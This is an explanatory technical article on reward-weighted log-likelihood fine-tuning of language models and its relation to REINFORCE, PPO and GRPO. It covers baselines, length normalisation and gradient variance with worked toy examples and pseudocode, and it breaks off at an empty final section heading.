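# Reward-weighted likelihood training for text generators and its relation to policy-gradient methods

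## What does it mean to weight a text's log-likelihood by a reward?

Reward-weighted likelihood training is a way of fine-tuning a language model. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability that the model gives to each text in a training set, counting every text equally. The reward-weighted version gives each text a score, the reward, and multiplies the text's contribution to training by that score, so a high-scoring text changes the model more than a low-scoring one. The change takes about one line of code. Much the same line is central to most reinforcement learning for language models, in which a model produces outputs, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring outputs more likely.

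### How a model assigns probability to a text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, it computes one score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. To write a reply, the program draws a token from this distribution, appends it, and repeats. The probability of a whole reply y with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$ is therefore a product,

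$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position t. The letter π comes from reinforcement learning, where a model seen as a probability distribution over its possible outputs goes by the name of policy.

Products of many small probabilities soon become too small for a computer to represent, and sums are easier to differentiate, as Lambert notes in *Course Prereqs*, a set of introductory slides on training language models. So training programs take the logarithm:

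$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The sequence log-likelihood is the sum of the log-probabilities of a text's tokens, each given the tokens before it. Suppose a reply has two tokens, the first with probability 0.2 and the second, given the first, with probability 0.5. The reply has probability 0.1, and its log-likelihood, using natural logarithms, is −1.61 − 0.69 = −2.30. Flipping the sign gives a loss, which training minimizes. *The Craft of Post-Training* (No Starch Press, 2026) equates an average loss of 2.3 per token with a probability of about 0.1 for the correct token, and a loss of 1.8 with about 0.165.

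Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies this loss to prompts paired with replies that somebody considers worth imitating. For instance, *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) defines the SFT loss as −log π(y\*|x), where y\* is an expert's solution to the problem x. The model conditions its predictions on the prompt's tokens, but the loss excludes them because the model should learn to answer prompts, not write them.

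The gradient of this loss with respect to the scores at each position is the model's predicted probabilities minus a vector that has a 1 at the token actually in the text and 0 everywhere else, a formula given in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026). Stepping against the gradient raises the actual token's score in proportion to one minus its probability, and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's own probability. The scores therefore barely change when the model already predicts the actual token with near certainty.

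SFT cannot account for some texts in the dataset being better than others. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes it as giving the gradient of every training text a weight of 1. The obvious modification is to give different texts different weights.

### Where the reward comes from

The reward r(x, y) is a single number that scores a finished reply y to a prompt x. It can come from almost anything that outputs a number.

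Early work used metrics of word overlap with a reference text, according to *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025). The best known is BLEU, which comes from machine translation. It calculates the share of a text's single words that also occur in a reference, does the same for runs of two, three and four words, and takes the geometric mean of the four shares. It then multiplies the result by a penalty if the text is too short. Chang, Kim and colleagues found in *BLEUBERI* (2025) that BLEU, given five references written by other language models, picked the same winner as human judges in 74.2% of about 900 pairs of chatbot replies. Always picking the longer reply agreed with the judges 65.1% of the time, and strong learned scoring models did only slightly better than BLEU. BLEU did poorly on mathematics, probably because two equivalent expressions may share few symbols.

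A better option for mathematics is an answer checker, which extracts the final answer from a reply, puts it in a standard form, compares it with the known answer, and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. For program code, the reward can come from running a set of tests. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey such rewards and warn against treating them as exact. They cite an audit in which four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference but written differently.

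There is often no reference for qualities such as tone or politeness. People can rate the replies, which is slow, or a learned classifier can do so instead. A sentiment classifier outputs the probability that a text is positive, and that probability can be used directly as the reward. A toxicity classifier works the same way, with the sign or the label reversed. *RL-IF* (2026) uses a hate-speech classifier to compute the reward for 30-token continuations that a language model writes from fairly toxic prompts.

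Rewards can give partial credit. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) gives the example of a prompt with three requirements: the reply must consist of three bullet points, name Paris, and avoid the word "travel". A pass/fail judge gives 0 to a reply that meets two of these requirements, while a checklist reward gives it 2/3. Partial credit preserves some training signal when few replies are perfect, but it also rewards replies that fail the task as stated.

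### The weighted loss

With a reward in hand, the reward-weighted loss for one text is

$$L(x, y) = -\,r(x,y)\,\log \pi(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x,y)\,\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

On the right-hand side, the same scalar multiplies every token's term. If the two-token reply from earlier has a reward of 0.5, its tokens contribute 0.5 × 1.61 and 0.5 × 0.69, for a total of 1.15. In a long answer, a brilliant step and an irrelevant paragraph get the same weight. *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues, 2025) uses this loss to train models to ask clarifying questions, and describes it as attributing the reward equally to all the actions in a conversation. This is a coarse way to assign credit, but a single reward for a whole text contains no information about which tokens were responsible for it. Methods that give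 each token its own weight have to estimate those weights, usually with a second trained network.

In pseudocode, for one prompt and one reply:

```
token_logp = log_probs(model, prompt, reply)   # one number per token
text_logp  = sum(token_logp * reply_mask)      # mask: 1 on reply tokens, 0 on the prompt
weight     = stop_gradient(reward(prompt, reply))
loss       = -weight * text_logp
loss.backward()                                # compute the gradient
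```

Setting `weight = 1` recovers SFT. Mukherjee and colleagues built their method by modifying the SFT code of a standard library. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert presents nearly the same lines as the core shared by policy-gradient methods, the branch of reinforcement learning that adjusts a model's output probabilities directly.

The `stop_gradient` call makes the program treat the reward as a constant. Usually this is the only option, because a human rating has no derivative with respect to the model's parameters, and even if a neural network computes the reward, gradients cannot pass back through the discrete tokens that the model sampled. The call changes the gradient when the weight is computed from the model's own probabilities, as in some newer variants of SFT. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* evaluates such weights at the current parameters,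 holds them fixed while computing the gradient, and notes that the resulting loss is a surrogate, a formula designed to produce the right gradient.

The value of the loss is therefore a poor measure of progress, unlike in ordinary training. When rewards are non-negative, a batch in which every reply earns a reward of 0 has the worst possible result, yet its loss is also 0, the lowest possible value.

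Many programs divide `text_logp` by T, the number of tokens in the reply. Each token's weight then becomes r/T, so a token in a four-token reply has weight r/4 and a token in a seven-token reply has weight r/7. The formulas here use the plain sum.

### Three replies to one prompt

The effect of the weight is easy to see in a model that receives only one prompt and can give only three replies, A, B and C. The model has one adjustable score per reply, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Scores of log 6, log 3 and 0 give probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The rewards could come from a checklist with two requirements, of which A meets neither, B meets one and C meets both.

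| Reply | Probability | Reward | −log π | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.51 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 2.30 | 2.30 |

The model's favourite reply is the worst one. Its expected reward, the average reward over replies sampled from it, is

$$J = 0.6 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.25.$$

A single training step on reply C alone, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight of 1, changes the scores of A, B and C by −0.06, −0.03 and +0.09, according to the gradient rule above. If only the weight differs, these changes are multiplied by the new weight.

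| Weight on C | A after the step | B after the step | C after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.585 | 0.302 | 0.113 |
| 2 | 0.570 | 0.302 | 0.128 |
| −1 | 0.614 | 0.298 | 0.088 |

A weight of 0 removes the text from the update, and a weight of 1 gives an SFT step. A weight of 2 has the same gradient as two copies of the text in the batch, and a negative weight lowers the text's probability. The probabilities of the other replies also change, because probabilities must sum to 1. Under positive weights, B's probability rises slightly even though its score falls, because A's score falls by more.

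The toy's three scores can be adjusted independently, but a real language model uses the same parameters for all replies to all prompts, so a step on one text also shifts the probability of similar texts. The toy also treats each reply as a single choice rather than a string of tokens, which matters little when the reward applies only to whole texts.

### Texts from the model and texts from elsewhere

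The explanation so far applies whether the model produced reply C, which would happen about once in ten tries, or a person wrote it. The pseudocode runs identically in both cases.

In reinforcement learning, a text is on-policy if it is sampled from the current policy, and off-policy if it came from anywhere else, such as an older copy of the model, another model, or people. The distribution that produced the texts is called the sampling distribution, written μ. In the toy example, on-policy training means that μ = π, so a batch of ten replies contains on average six copies of A, three of B and one of C. A dataset of human-written answers might contain only C.

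People who train models on preference data use the term more loosely, according to the RLHF Book's *Definitions*, an appendix to Lambert's textbook. They also call texts on-policy if they came from the same edition of the model before that training began. The mathematics requires the strict definition, which is hard to satisfy. The weight-1 step above raised C's probability from 0.100 to 0.113, so any replies left over from before the step are already slightly off-policy. Lambert reports that it is common to take one to four gradient steps on each batch, and that large systems generate text and update the model on separate machines that are never perfectly synchronized. Training that engineers call on-policy is therefore often slightly off-policy. Mukherjee and colleagues train much further off-policy, because they collect conversations once, score them, and train on the fixed set.

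Researchers distinguish supervised learning from reinforcement learning in different ways. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does so by the source of the texts, which are expert-annotated pairs in supervised learning and the model's own generations in reinforcement learning. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) presents supervised fine-tuning as a special case of the policy gradient, with a fixed dataset and a constant weight of 1. Mukherjee and colleagues call their weighted training on stored conversations offline reinforcement learning. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, observe that most reinforcement learning of language models "looks like supervised learning", except that the model being trained generates the texts. Their examples include REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992.

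The choice of label matters because these procedures don't all have the same effect on the model. A training step that makes some well-scored text more likely may not raise J, the average score of what the model writes by itself. When does weighting the loss by a reward amount to reinforcement learning?

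## When is the weighted loss a policy gradient?

Gradient descent on the weighted loss is, on average, gradient ascent on the expected reward J if the texts are freshly sampled from the current model and weighted by their rewards. The proof needs one identity from calculus.

### Deriving the gradient

Let θ stand for the model's parameters. For one prompt x, J is a sum over every reply the model could write:

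$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y).$$

(With many prompts, J is the average of this quantity over the prompts, and the argument is the same.) A change in θ changes the probabilities but not the rewards, so

$$\nabla J = \sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

This sum is too long to compute, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ replies of ten tokens each. Sampling is the usual way to estimate a long sum, but it works for averages, in which each term is multiplied by its probability. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* that this sum does not have that form. The ∇π terms are not a probability distribution, as Lambert notes in *Lecture 3*, so a program cannot sample from them.

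The way out is the chain rule for logarithms, ∇log π = ∇π / π, which rearranges to ∇π = π ∇log π. Substituting this into the sum gives

$$\nabla J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big].$$

The right-hand side is an average over replies that the model writes. A program can estimate it by sampling some replies, computing r ∇log π for each, and taking the mean. The code does not need to multiply by π because more likely replies already appear more often in the batch. Since r ∇log π is the negative gradient of the weighted loss −r log π, a gradient descent step on this loss follows the gradient of J on average.

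The derivation does not differentiate r. A pass/fail checker can jump from 0 to 1 when a single digit changes, so it has no useful derivative, but the probability that the model writes a passing answer still varies smoothly with θ. Davis and Recht observe that J equals this probability when rewards are 0 or 1. They also point out that if the model never writes a correct answer, every sampled reward is 0 and so is every update, a limit that no refinement of the method removes.

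### The three replies again

For the toy model with replies A, B and C, the sum is short enough to do exactly. Raising the score of reply i raises its own probability at the rate $\pi_i(1-\pi_i)$ and lowers each other probability $\pi_j$ at the rate $\pi_i \pi_j$. Multiplying these rates by the rewards and adding them up gives

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial s_i} = \pi_i\,(r_i - J),$$

where $s_i$ is the score of reply i. With J = 0.25, the gradient is 0.6 × (0 − 0.25) = −0.15 for A, 0.3 × (0.5 − 0.25) = +0.075 for B, and 0.1 × (1 − 0.25) = +0.075 for C. B and C get the same push even though C has twice the reward. C's reward exceeds J by three times as much, but the model writes B three times as often.

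The weighted loss gets to the same numbers without anyone computing J. Each sampled reply pushes its own score up by r(1 − π) and every other score down by r times that reply's probability:

| Sampled reply | Probability | Reward | Push on A | Push on B | Push on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.30 | +0.35 | −0.05 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.60 | −0.30 | +0.90 |
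| Average | | | −0.15 | +0.075 | +0.075 |

The last row is the average of the others, weighted by their probabilities. A step along it with a learning rate of 0.1 raises J from 0.25 to about 0.253. No single sample gives that step. The model writes A 60% of the time, which produces no update, and when it writes C, the update pushes B down.

### Williams and REINFORCE

The result is older than language models. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, proved it for neural networks whose units produce random outputs, typically a 1 with some probability p and a 0 otherwise. Every unit receives the same reward r, and each weight w in the network then changes by

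$$\Delta w = \alpha\,(r - b)\,\frac{\partial \log g}{\partial w},$$

where α is a learning rate, g is the probability of the output that the unit actually produced, and b is a baseline, a number that may not depend on that output. Setting b = 0 gives the reward-weighted log-likelihood update. Williams called any rule of this form a REINFORCE algorithm, after "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor x Offset Reinforcement x Characteristic Eligibility". The last of these is the derivative of the log-probability. Lambert suspects that the acronym came first and the phrase second.

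Williams's first theorem is that if all weights share one learning rate α, the average update equals α times the gradient of expected reward. If the learning rates differ, the average update still never points against that gradient. The expectation also covers randomness in the reward, so a rating may depend on who gives it. A second theorem extends the result to episodes of several steps with a single reward at the end, as when a model writes a text token by token and gets a score when it finishes.

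Both theorems describe the average update, not where training ends up. Williams had no general proof of convergence, and cited a simple two-action learner that is a special case of REINFORCE. Its average step favours the better action, but it always settles permanently on one action and has some chance of settling on the worse one. Similarly, in the toy example, a lucky run of Bs early on could make B so probable that the model hardly ever writes C again.

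### What the equivalence requires

One round of training that meets the conditions looks like this:

```
replies = sample(model, prompt, n)                  # from the current parameters
weights = [reward(prompt, y) for y in replies]      # plain numbers, no gradient
loss    = -mean(w * text_logp(model, prompt, y)
                for w, y in zip(weights, replies))
loss.backward()
optimizer.step()                                    # one step, then sample again
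```

The `sample` line matters most. If the replies come from a distribution μ other than π, the expected update is $\sum_y \mu\, r\, \nabla \log \pi$, and the identity no longer reduces it to ∇J. For instance, sampling A, B and C equally often would give average pushes of −0.30, +0.02 and +0.28, which is the gradient of a different objective. This mismatch is easy to introduce by accident. Sampling at a reduced temperature makes likely tokens even likelier, so μ no longer matches π. Excluding improbable tokens also makes the two differ. Lambert adds that the generation and training software can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even with identical parameters, because their numerical precision and low-level code differ.

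The reward must also be independent of θ. If it isn't, the product rule adds a term E[∇r] to the gradient of J, and the weighted loss leaves that term out. Differentiating through the weight does not fix this, because it adds log π ∇r instead of ∇r.

Finally, the program must treat the sampled replies as fixed data. This is less obvious than it sounds. Averaged over the model's own replies, the loss is

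$$-\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where π appears twice, once as the frequency of each reply and once inside the logarithm. The policy gradient comes from differentiating only the logarithm. Somebody who carefully differentiated the whole expression and minimised it would, in the toy, push A's score up by 0.10 and C's down by 0.11, favouring the worst reply over the best.

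### Why the loss does not report progress

That odd result arises because a low loss does not mean a good model, as with the all-zero batch in the previous section. The toy example's average loss starts at 0.41 and would fall to 0 whether the model always wrote C or always wrote A.

OpenAI's *Extra Material*, a code tutorial on policy gradients, puts "loss" in quotation marks because the function is useful only because its gradient equals minus the gradient of performance, when evaluated at the current parameters on data sampled with those parameters. The average reward of fresh samples is the measure of progress during training.

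After one step, even the gradient of the loss is no longer guaranteed to estimate the policy gradient, because the batch now comes from an earlier version of the model. Suppose training has brought the probabilities of A, B and C to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, so that J = 0.75, and the next batch is a single B. Repeated steps on that batch drive the loss from 0.60 towards 0 by making B more likely, while J falls towards 0.5, the reward of a model that writes only B. With negative weights the loss has no lower limit, and OpenAI warns that driving it towards minus infinity usually wrecks the policy. On-policy algorithms therefore discard each batch after the update and collect new data, as *On-Policy Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning Without On-Policy Sampling* (2023) explains.

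A single step on a fresh batch can also lower J if the sample is unrepresentative or the learning rate is too large. But the first step follows the gradient of J on average, while later steps on the same batch do not.

### One reward for many tokens

Since the log-likelihood of a text is a sum over its tokens, the policy gradient is too:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\, \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \right].$$

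On fresh samples, the gradient is the same whether one treats the whole text as a single action or each token as an action that receives the full reward.

Neither view identifies which tokens contributed to the reward. In the earlier checklist example, a reply that breaks only the ban on "travel" still scores 2/3, so the update raises the probabilities of "Paris" and "travel" with the same weight.

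A partial remedy used in games and robotics is to weight each action only by the rewards that come after it. Shen and colleagues prove that this leaves the expected gradient unchanged, since an action cannot affect earlier rewards. The remedy doesn't help when a text receives only one final score, because that score comes after every token.

Averaging over many samples separates the tokens that affect the reward from those that don't. Suppose a reply has two tokens. The first is right or wrong, with probability 0.5 each. The second is a comma or a dash, also with probability 0.5 each. The reward is 1 if the first token is right and 0 otherwise, whatever the second token is. When the model writes the right token and a comma, the update raises both of their scores by 0.5, even though the comma didn't affect the reward. But the right token followed by a dash is equally likely and earns the same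 reward, and that update lowers the comma's score by 0.5. Averaged over the four possible replies, the comma's score changes by 0 and the right token's score rises by 0.25.

The credit is therefore correct on average but often wrong in any one sample, so training takes many samples for the errors to cancel. Williams found the episodic version of REINFORCE especially slow in simulations, and attributed this to the way it spreads credit or blame evenly over all past steps.

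### PPO on fresh data

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that early work on training language models from human feedback relied on heavily, looks quite different from a weighted log-likelihood. For each token it maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big), \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

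where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the text, clip forces the ratio $\rho_t$ into the stated range, and $A_t$ is the advantage, meaning the reward minus a baseline. There is no logarithm in sight. On a fresh batch, however, $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ are the same, so every ratio is 1 and the clip and the minimum do nothing. *Temporal Gradient Inversion for Private Trajectory Reconstruction in Embodied Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supplies the detail that makes this hold for gradients as well as values: 1 lies strictly inside the range and the ratio varies continuously, so small changes in θ don't trigger the clip either. What remains is $A_t \nabla \pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{old}}$, which equals $A_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta$ when the two policies coincide. That is the REINFORCE update with the advantage as the weight.

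Huang, Kanervisto and colleagues (2022) tested this experimentally in *A2C is a special case of PPO*. A2C (advantage actor-critic) weights log-probabilities directly by advantages. They trained A2C and PPO to balance a pole on a moving cart, with matching settings and random seeds and one update on each whole batch. After 3,000 steps, the two networks were identical.

The algorithms differ from the second step on a batch onward. The ratio then partly corrects for the change in the policy, and the clip limits how far the update can go. With ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by more than 20%. The correction is approximate, and *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) claims a match with the true gradient only at the policy that generated the data. The approximation is worse for long texts.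 The ratio for a whole text is the product of its tokens' ratios, and *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) shows that a token-by-token objective keeps only the first-order part of that product. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 0.1% more likely, the whole text becomes 2.7 times as likely, while the first-order formula gives 2.

### Dividing by length

If each text's loss is divided by its length T, its weight becomes r/T. This weight also scores a finished text, so by the derivation above, the update on fresh samples is still a policy gradient, but one that follows the gradient of the average of r/T instead of r. A correct answer of 100 tokens now gets a reward of 0.01 and one of 400 tokens gets 0.0025, so training favors shorter correct answers.

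Without a baseline, a wrong answer with a reward of 0 has a weight of 0 whatever its length. Most programs subtract a baseline, however. If the baseline is 0.5, the wrong answer has a weight of −0.5, or −0.005 per token over 100 tokens and −0.00125 over 400. Training then lowers the probability of each token less strongly in a long wrong answer than in a short one.

This may explain why replies from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1-Zero grew steadily longer during training, which many people took as a sign of developing reasoning skills. DeepSeek trained the model with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that samples several replies to each prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that GRPO's division by length could be partly responsible. When they removed it, along with GRPO's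 division by the standard deviation of the rewards, wrong answers stopped growing ever longer. Removing both at once does not isolate the effect of the length term, but *RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports the same explanation. Its models wrote longer outputs when trained on both correct and incorrect replies than when trained only on correct ones. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) also reports that a small Qwen model's incorrect answers were longer than its correct ones under GRPO, though hard questions could produce that gap even if the loss did not.

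How much the bias matters in practice is less settled. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) considers it minor within a single GRPO step, where the contributions of good and bad replies roughly balance. The paper considers it more serious in GSPO, a variant that computes one ratio per text and clips far more tokens.

Liu and colleagues found the same division in every popular open-source version of PPO they examined, although PPO's stated objective does not contain it. They suspect that it came from pretraining code, which packs tokens into blocks of fixed length, so dividing by block length is harmless there.

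Here are the common choices for a batch of two replies, one of 4 tokens and one of 7, both with reward r:

| Divisor | Weight per token, 4-token reply | Weight per token, 7-token reply | What the update follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | r | r | Gradient of J |
| The reply's own length | r/4 | r/7 | Gradient of the average of r/T |
| Total tokens in the batch | r/11 | r/11 | Roughly the gradient of J, rescaled |
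| A fixed constant L | r/L | r/L | Gradient of J, rescaled |

The third row is only approximate because the batch total depends on which replies the model wrote, so batches of short replies get more weight. Dividing by a fixed constant, such as the maximum reply length, avoids this and is equivalent to changing the learning rate.

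## Why are the updates noisy, and what reduces the noise?

The reward-weighted update follows the policy gradient on average, but each training step uses only a few sampled texts, and their average can point in quite a different direction. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, measure this noise by the total variance, the expected squared distance between the estimated gradient g and the true one:

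$$\mathbb{V}[g] = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert g - \nabla J\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert g\rVert^2 - \lVert \nabla J\rVert^2.$$

The second form holds because the mean of g is ∇J, and it is the easier one to calculate.

### The noise in the toy example

When the model writes reply i, the one-sample gradient is $r_i(e_i - \pi)$, where π is the list of the three probabilities and $e_i$ has a 1 at reply i and 0 elsewhere. Its squared length is

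$$r_i^2\,\Big(1 - 2\pi_i + \sum_j \pi_j^2\Big).$$

The factor in brackets is 0.26 for A, 0.86 for B and 1.26 for C, so an unlikely reply moves the scores further than a likely one with the same reward. Averaging over the three replies gives $\mathbb{E}\lVert g\rVert^2$ = 0.3 × 0.5² × 0.86 + 0.1 × 1² × 1.26 = 0.191. Subtracting 0.034, the squared length of the true gradient (−0.15, +0.075, +0.075), gives a total variance of about 0.157.

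The variance is thus 4.6 times the squared length of the gradient. Averaging n independent replies divides the variance by n, so with about five replies the typical error is about as large as the gradient itself. The typical error shrinks as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many replies.

Adding 10 to every reward leaves C ahead of A by 1 and ∇J unchanged, but raises the total variance to about 59. Reducing the noise to the size of the signal would then take about 1,760 replies. When the model writes A, its worst reply, the update now raises A's score by 10 × 0.4 = 4, although the true gradient lowers it by 0.15. The average update is still correct only because each B or C reply lowers A's score by more than 6.

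This problem arises in practice because many rewards have an arbitrary zero. For example, *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) trains its reward models on pairs of replies, with a loss that depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding a constant to all the scores leaves that loss unchanged, so training does not fix where zero lies.

### Rare rewards and long texts

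Rare rewards make the updates noisier. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and the reward is 1 for a solution and 0 otherwise. A batch of 100 replies then contains no solution about 90% of the time, and the update is zero. The other batches supply the whole gradient, so their updates are on average about ten times too large.

Longer texts also make the updates noisier. Each update sums one gradient term per token, all multiplied by the same reward, and Li and colleagues compare the growth of this sum's variance to a random walk.

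Suppose that, in the earlier example of the comma and the dash, n irrelevant tokens instead of one follow the token that decides the reward. If every position has its own pair of scores, the squared length of the true gradient is 0.125 for any n, but the total variance grows as 0.125 + 0.25n. It is 0.375 for one irrelevant token and about 25 for a hundred.

### Subtracting a baseline

The standard remedy is the baseline b from Williams's rule, which changes the weight from r to r − b. It seems as if this should change what the model learns, since a reply with a reward below b now gets a negative weight. On fresh samples it doesn't, provided that b does not depend on the sampled reply. The baseline's contribution to the average update is

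$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[b\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big] = b\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\frac{\nabla\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)} = b\,\nabla\sum_y \pi(y\mid x) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0.$$

The baseline b doesn't change the expected update. Its contribution is b times the sum of the gradients of the probabilities, which is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. This derivation assumes that the texts are sampled from π, which is why baselines behave differently off-policy.

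In the toy example, a baseline equal to the expected reward, 0.25, gives A, B and C the weights −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75.

| Sampled reply | Probability | Weight | Push on A | Push on B | Push on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | −0.25 | −0.10 | +0.075 | +0.025 |
| B | 0.3 | +0.25 | −0.15 | +0.175 | −0.025 |
| C | 0.1 | +0.75 | −0.45 | −0.225 | +0.675 |
| Average | | | −0.15 | +0.075 | +0.075 |

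The last row is the same as without a baseline, but the total variance has fallen from 0.157 to 0.063. A, which used to produce no update, now moves all three scores in the right direction. If every reward goes up by 10, a baseline of 10.25 gives the same weights and the same variance.

The expected reward is a good baseline but not usually the best one. The variance is a quadratic function of b, and Li and colleagues derive its minimum,

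$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[r\,\lVert\nabla\log\pi\rVert^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\nabla\log\pi\rVert^2\big]},$$

an average reward in which replies with longer gradients count for more. In the toy that is 0.472, because the rare replies B and C have the longest gradients, and it lowers the variance to 0.036. A poor baseline can do harm: b = 1 gives 0.187, which is worse than no baseline at all.

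A baseline also does little about the other sources of noise. When one reply in 1,000 succeeds, subtracting a mean reward of 0.001 hardly changes the weights. In the comma example, a baseline of 0.5 removes all the noise at the token that matters but only halves it at each irrelevant token, so a hundred irrelevant tokens still leave a variance of 12.5.

### What the baseline may depend on

The proof still holds if b depends on the prompt and on other replies to it. For a single token's term, b may also depend on earlier tokens, because the same argument applies to that token's distribution given everything before it. PPO trains a second network, called a critic or value network, to predict the final reward from each unfinished text, and uses that prediction as b.

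The baseline b must not depend on the choice whose gradient it multiplies. In the extreme case, a baseline equal to each reply's own reward would make every weight zero, and the model would learn nothing.

Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) encountered a milder form of this problem in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*. Their method, POISE, predicts the expected reward with a linear regression on the model's internal activations, including those from the reply it has just written. To keep the gradient unbiased, they sample two replies to each prompt and compute each reply's baseline from the other's activations. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way averaged 50.1 on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 40.7 when they used each reply's own activations.

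The second version also sampled one reply per prompt instead of two, so the comparison changes two things. But a third version, which sampled one reply and used only the prompt's activations, reached 47.5. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from the dependence on the reply.

### Four ways to get one

The simplest baseline is a running mean of the rewards seen so far in training. It removes an arbitrary offset from the rewards and takes almost no computation. Strictly, the program should add a new reward to the mean only after using the old mean as the baseline for that reward. The weakness of this method is that it uses the same baseline for every prompt. If half the prompts have a success rate of 0.9 and half have 0.1, the mean settles near 0.5, and most replies to the easy prompts get a positive weight simply because the prompts are easy.

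Self-critical training uses the reward of the model's greedy reply as the baseline for each prompt. The model produces this reply by taking the most probable token at every step. Greedy decoding involves no chance, so the baseline is independent of the sampled reply. A sample gets a positive weight only if its reward is higher than the greedy reply's. ReMax, introduced by Li and colleagues in 2023, is a language-model method of this kind. This baseline does not always reduce the variance. In the toy example, the greedy reply is A, with a reward of 0, so the baseline is 0 and the variance stays at 0.157. If 10 were added to every reward, the baseline would be 10 and the variance would still be 0.157, so the method does remove the offset. It also requires an extra generation per prompt, which is used only to compute the baseline.

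REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) puts every generation to use. The program samples K replies to the same prompt, and the baseline for each reply is the average reward of the other K − 1:

```
rewards = [reward(prompt, y) for y in replies]     # K replies to one prompt
total   = sum(rewards)
weights = [r - (total - r) / (K - 1) for r in rewards]
```

Ahmadian and colleagues take the method from Kool and colleagues' 2019 paper, *Buy 4 REINFORCE samples, get a baseline for free!* Suppose the four samples are A, A, B and C, with rewards of 0, 0, 0.5 and 1. The baselines are 0.5, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17, and the weights are −0.5, −0.5, +0.17 and +0.83.

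The fourth option is the plain group mean, which GRPO uses. In this example the mean is 0.375, so the weights are −0.375, −0.375, +0.125 and +0.625. Each reply contributes to its own baseline, which violates an assumption of the proof. This has little effect because every weight is three quarters of the RLOO weight. Lambert shows that for K replies the factor is (K − 1)/K. The expected update has the right direction but is too small, and a slightly higher learning rate corrects this.

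The bias changes the direction of training when the factor (K − 1)/K differs between prompts. If some prompts have two replies and others have sixteen, those with two get 1/2 of their proper gradient and those with sixteen get 15/16. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which further changes the relative weight of different prompts. With only one reply (K = 1), the group mean equals that reply's reward, so there is no update.

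A baseline estimated from a few samples is itself noisy. For the toy, the total variance of the average gradient over K replies is:

| Replies (K) | No baseline | RLOO | Exact baseline of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.078 | 0.079 | 0.032 |
| 4 | 0.039 | 0.024 | 0.016 |
| 8 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

With two replies, the noise in the RLOO baseline cancels the whole benefit of using a baseline. With eight, RLOO is close to the exact baseline. Adding 10 to every reward would change the first column to 30, 15 and 7 and leave the other two columns unchanged.

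### MIXER and the choice of starting point

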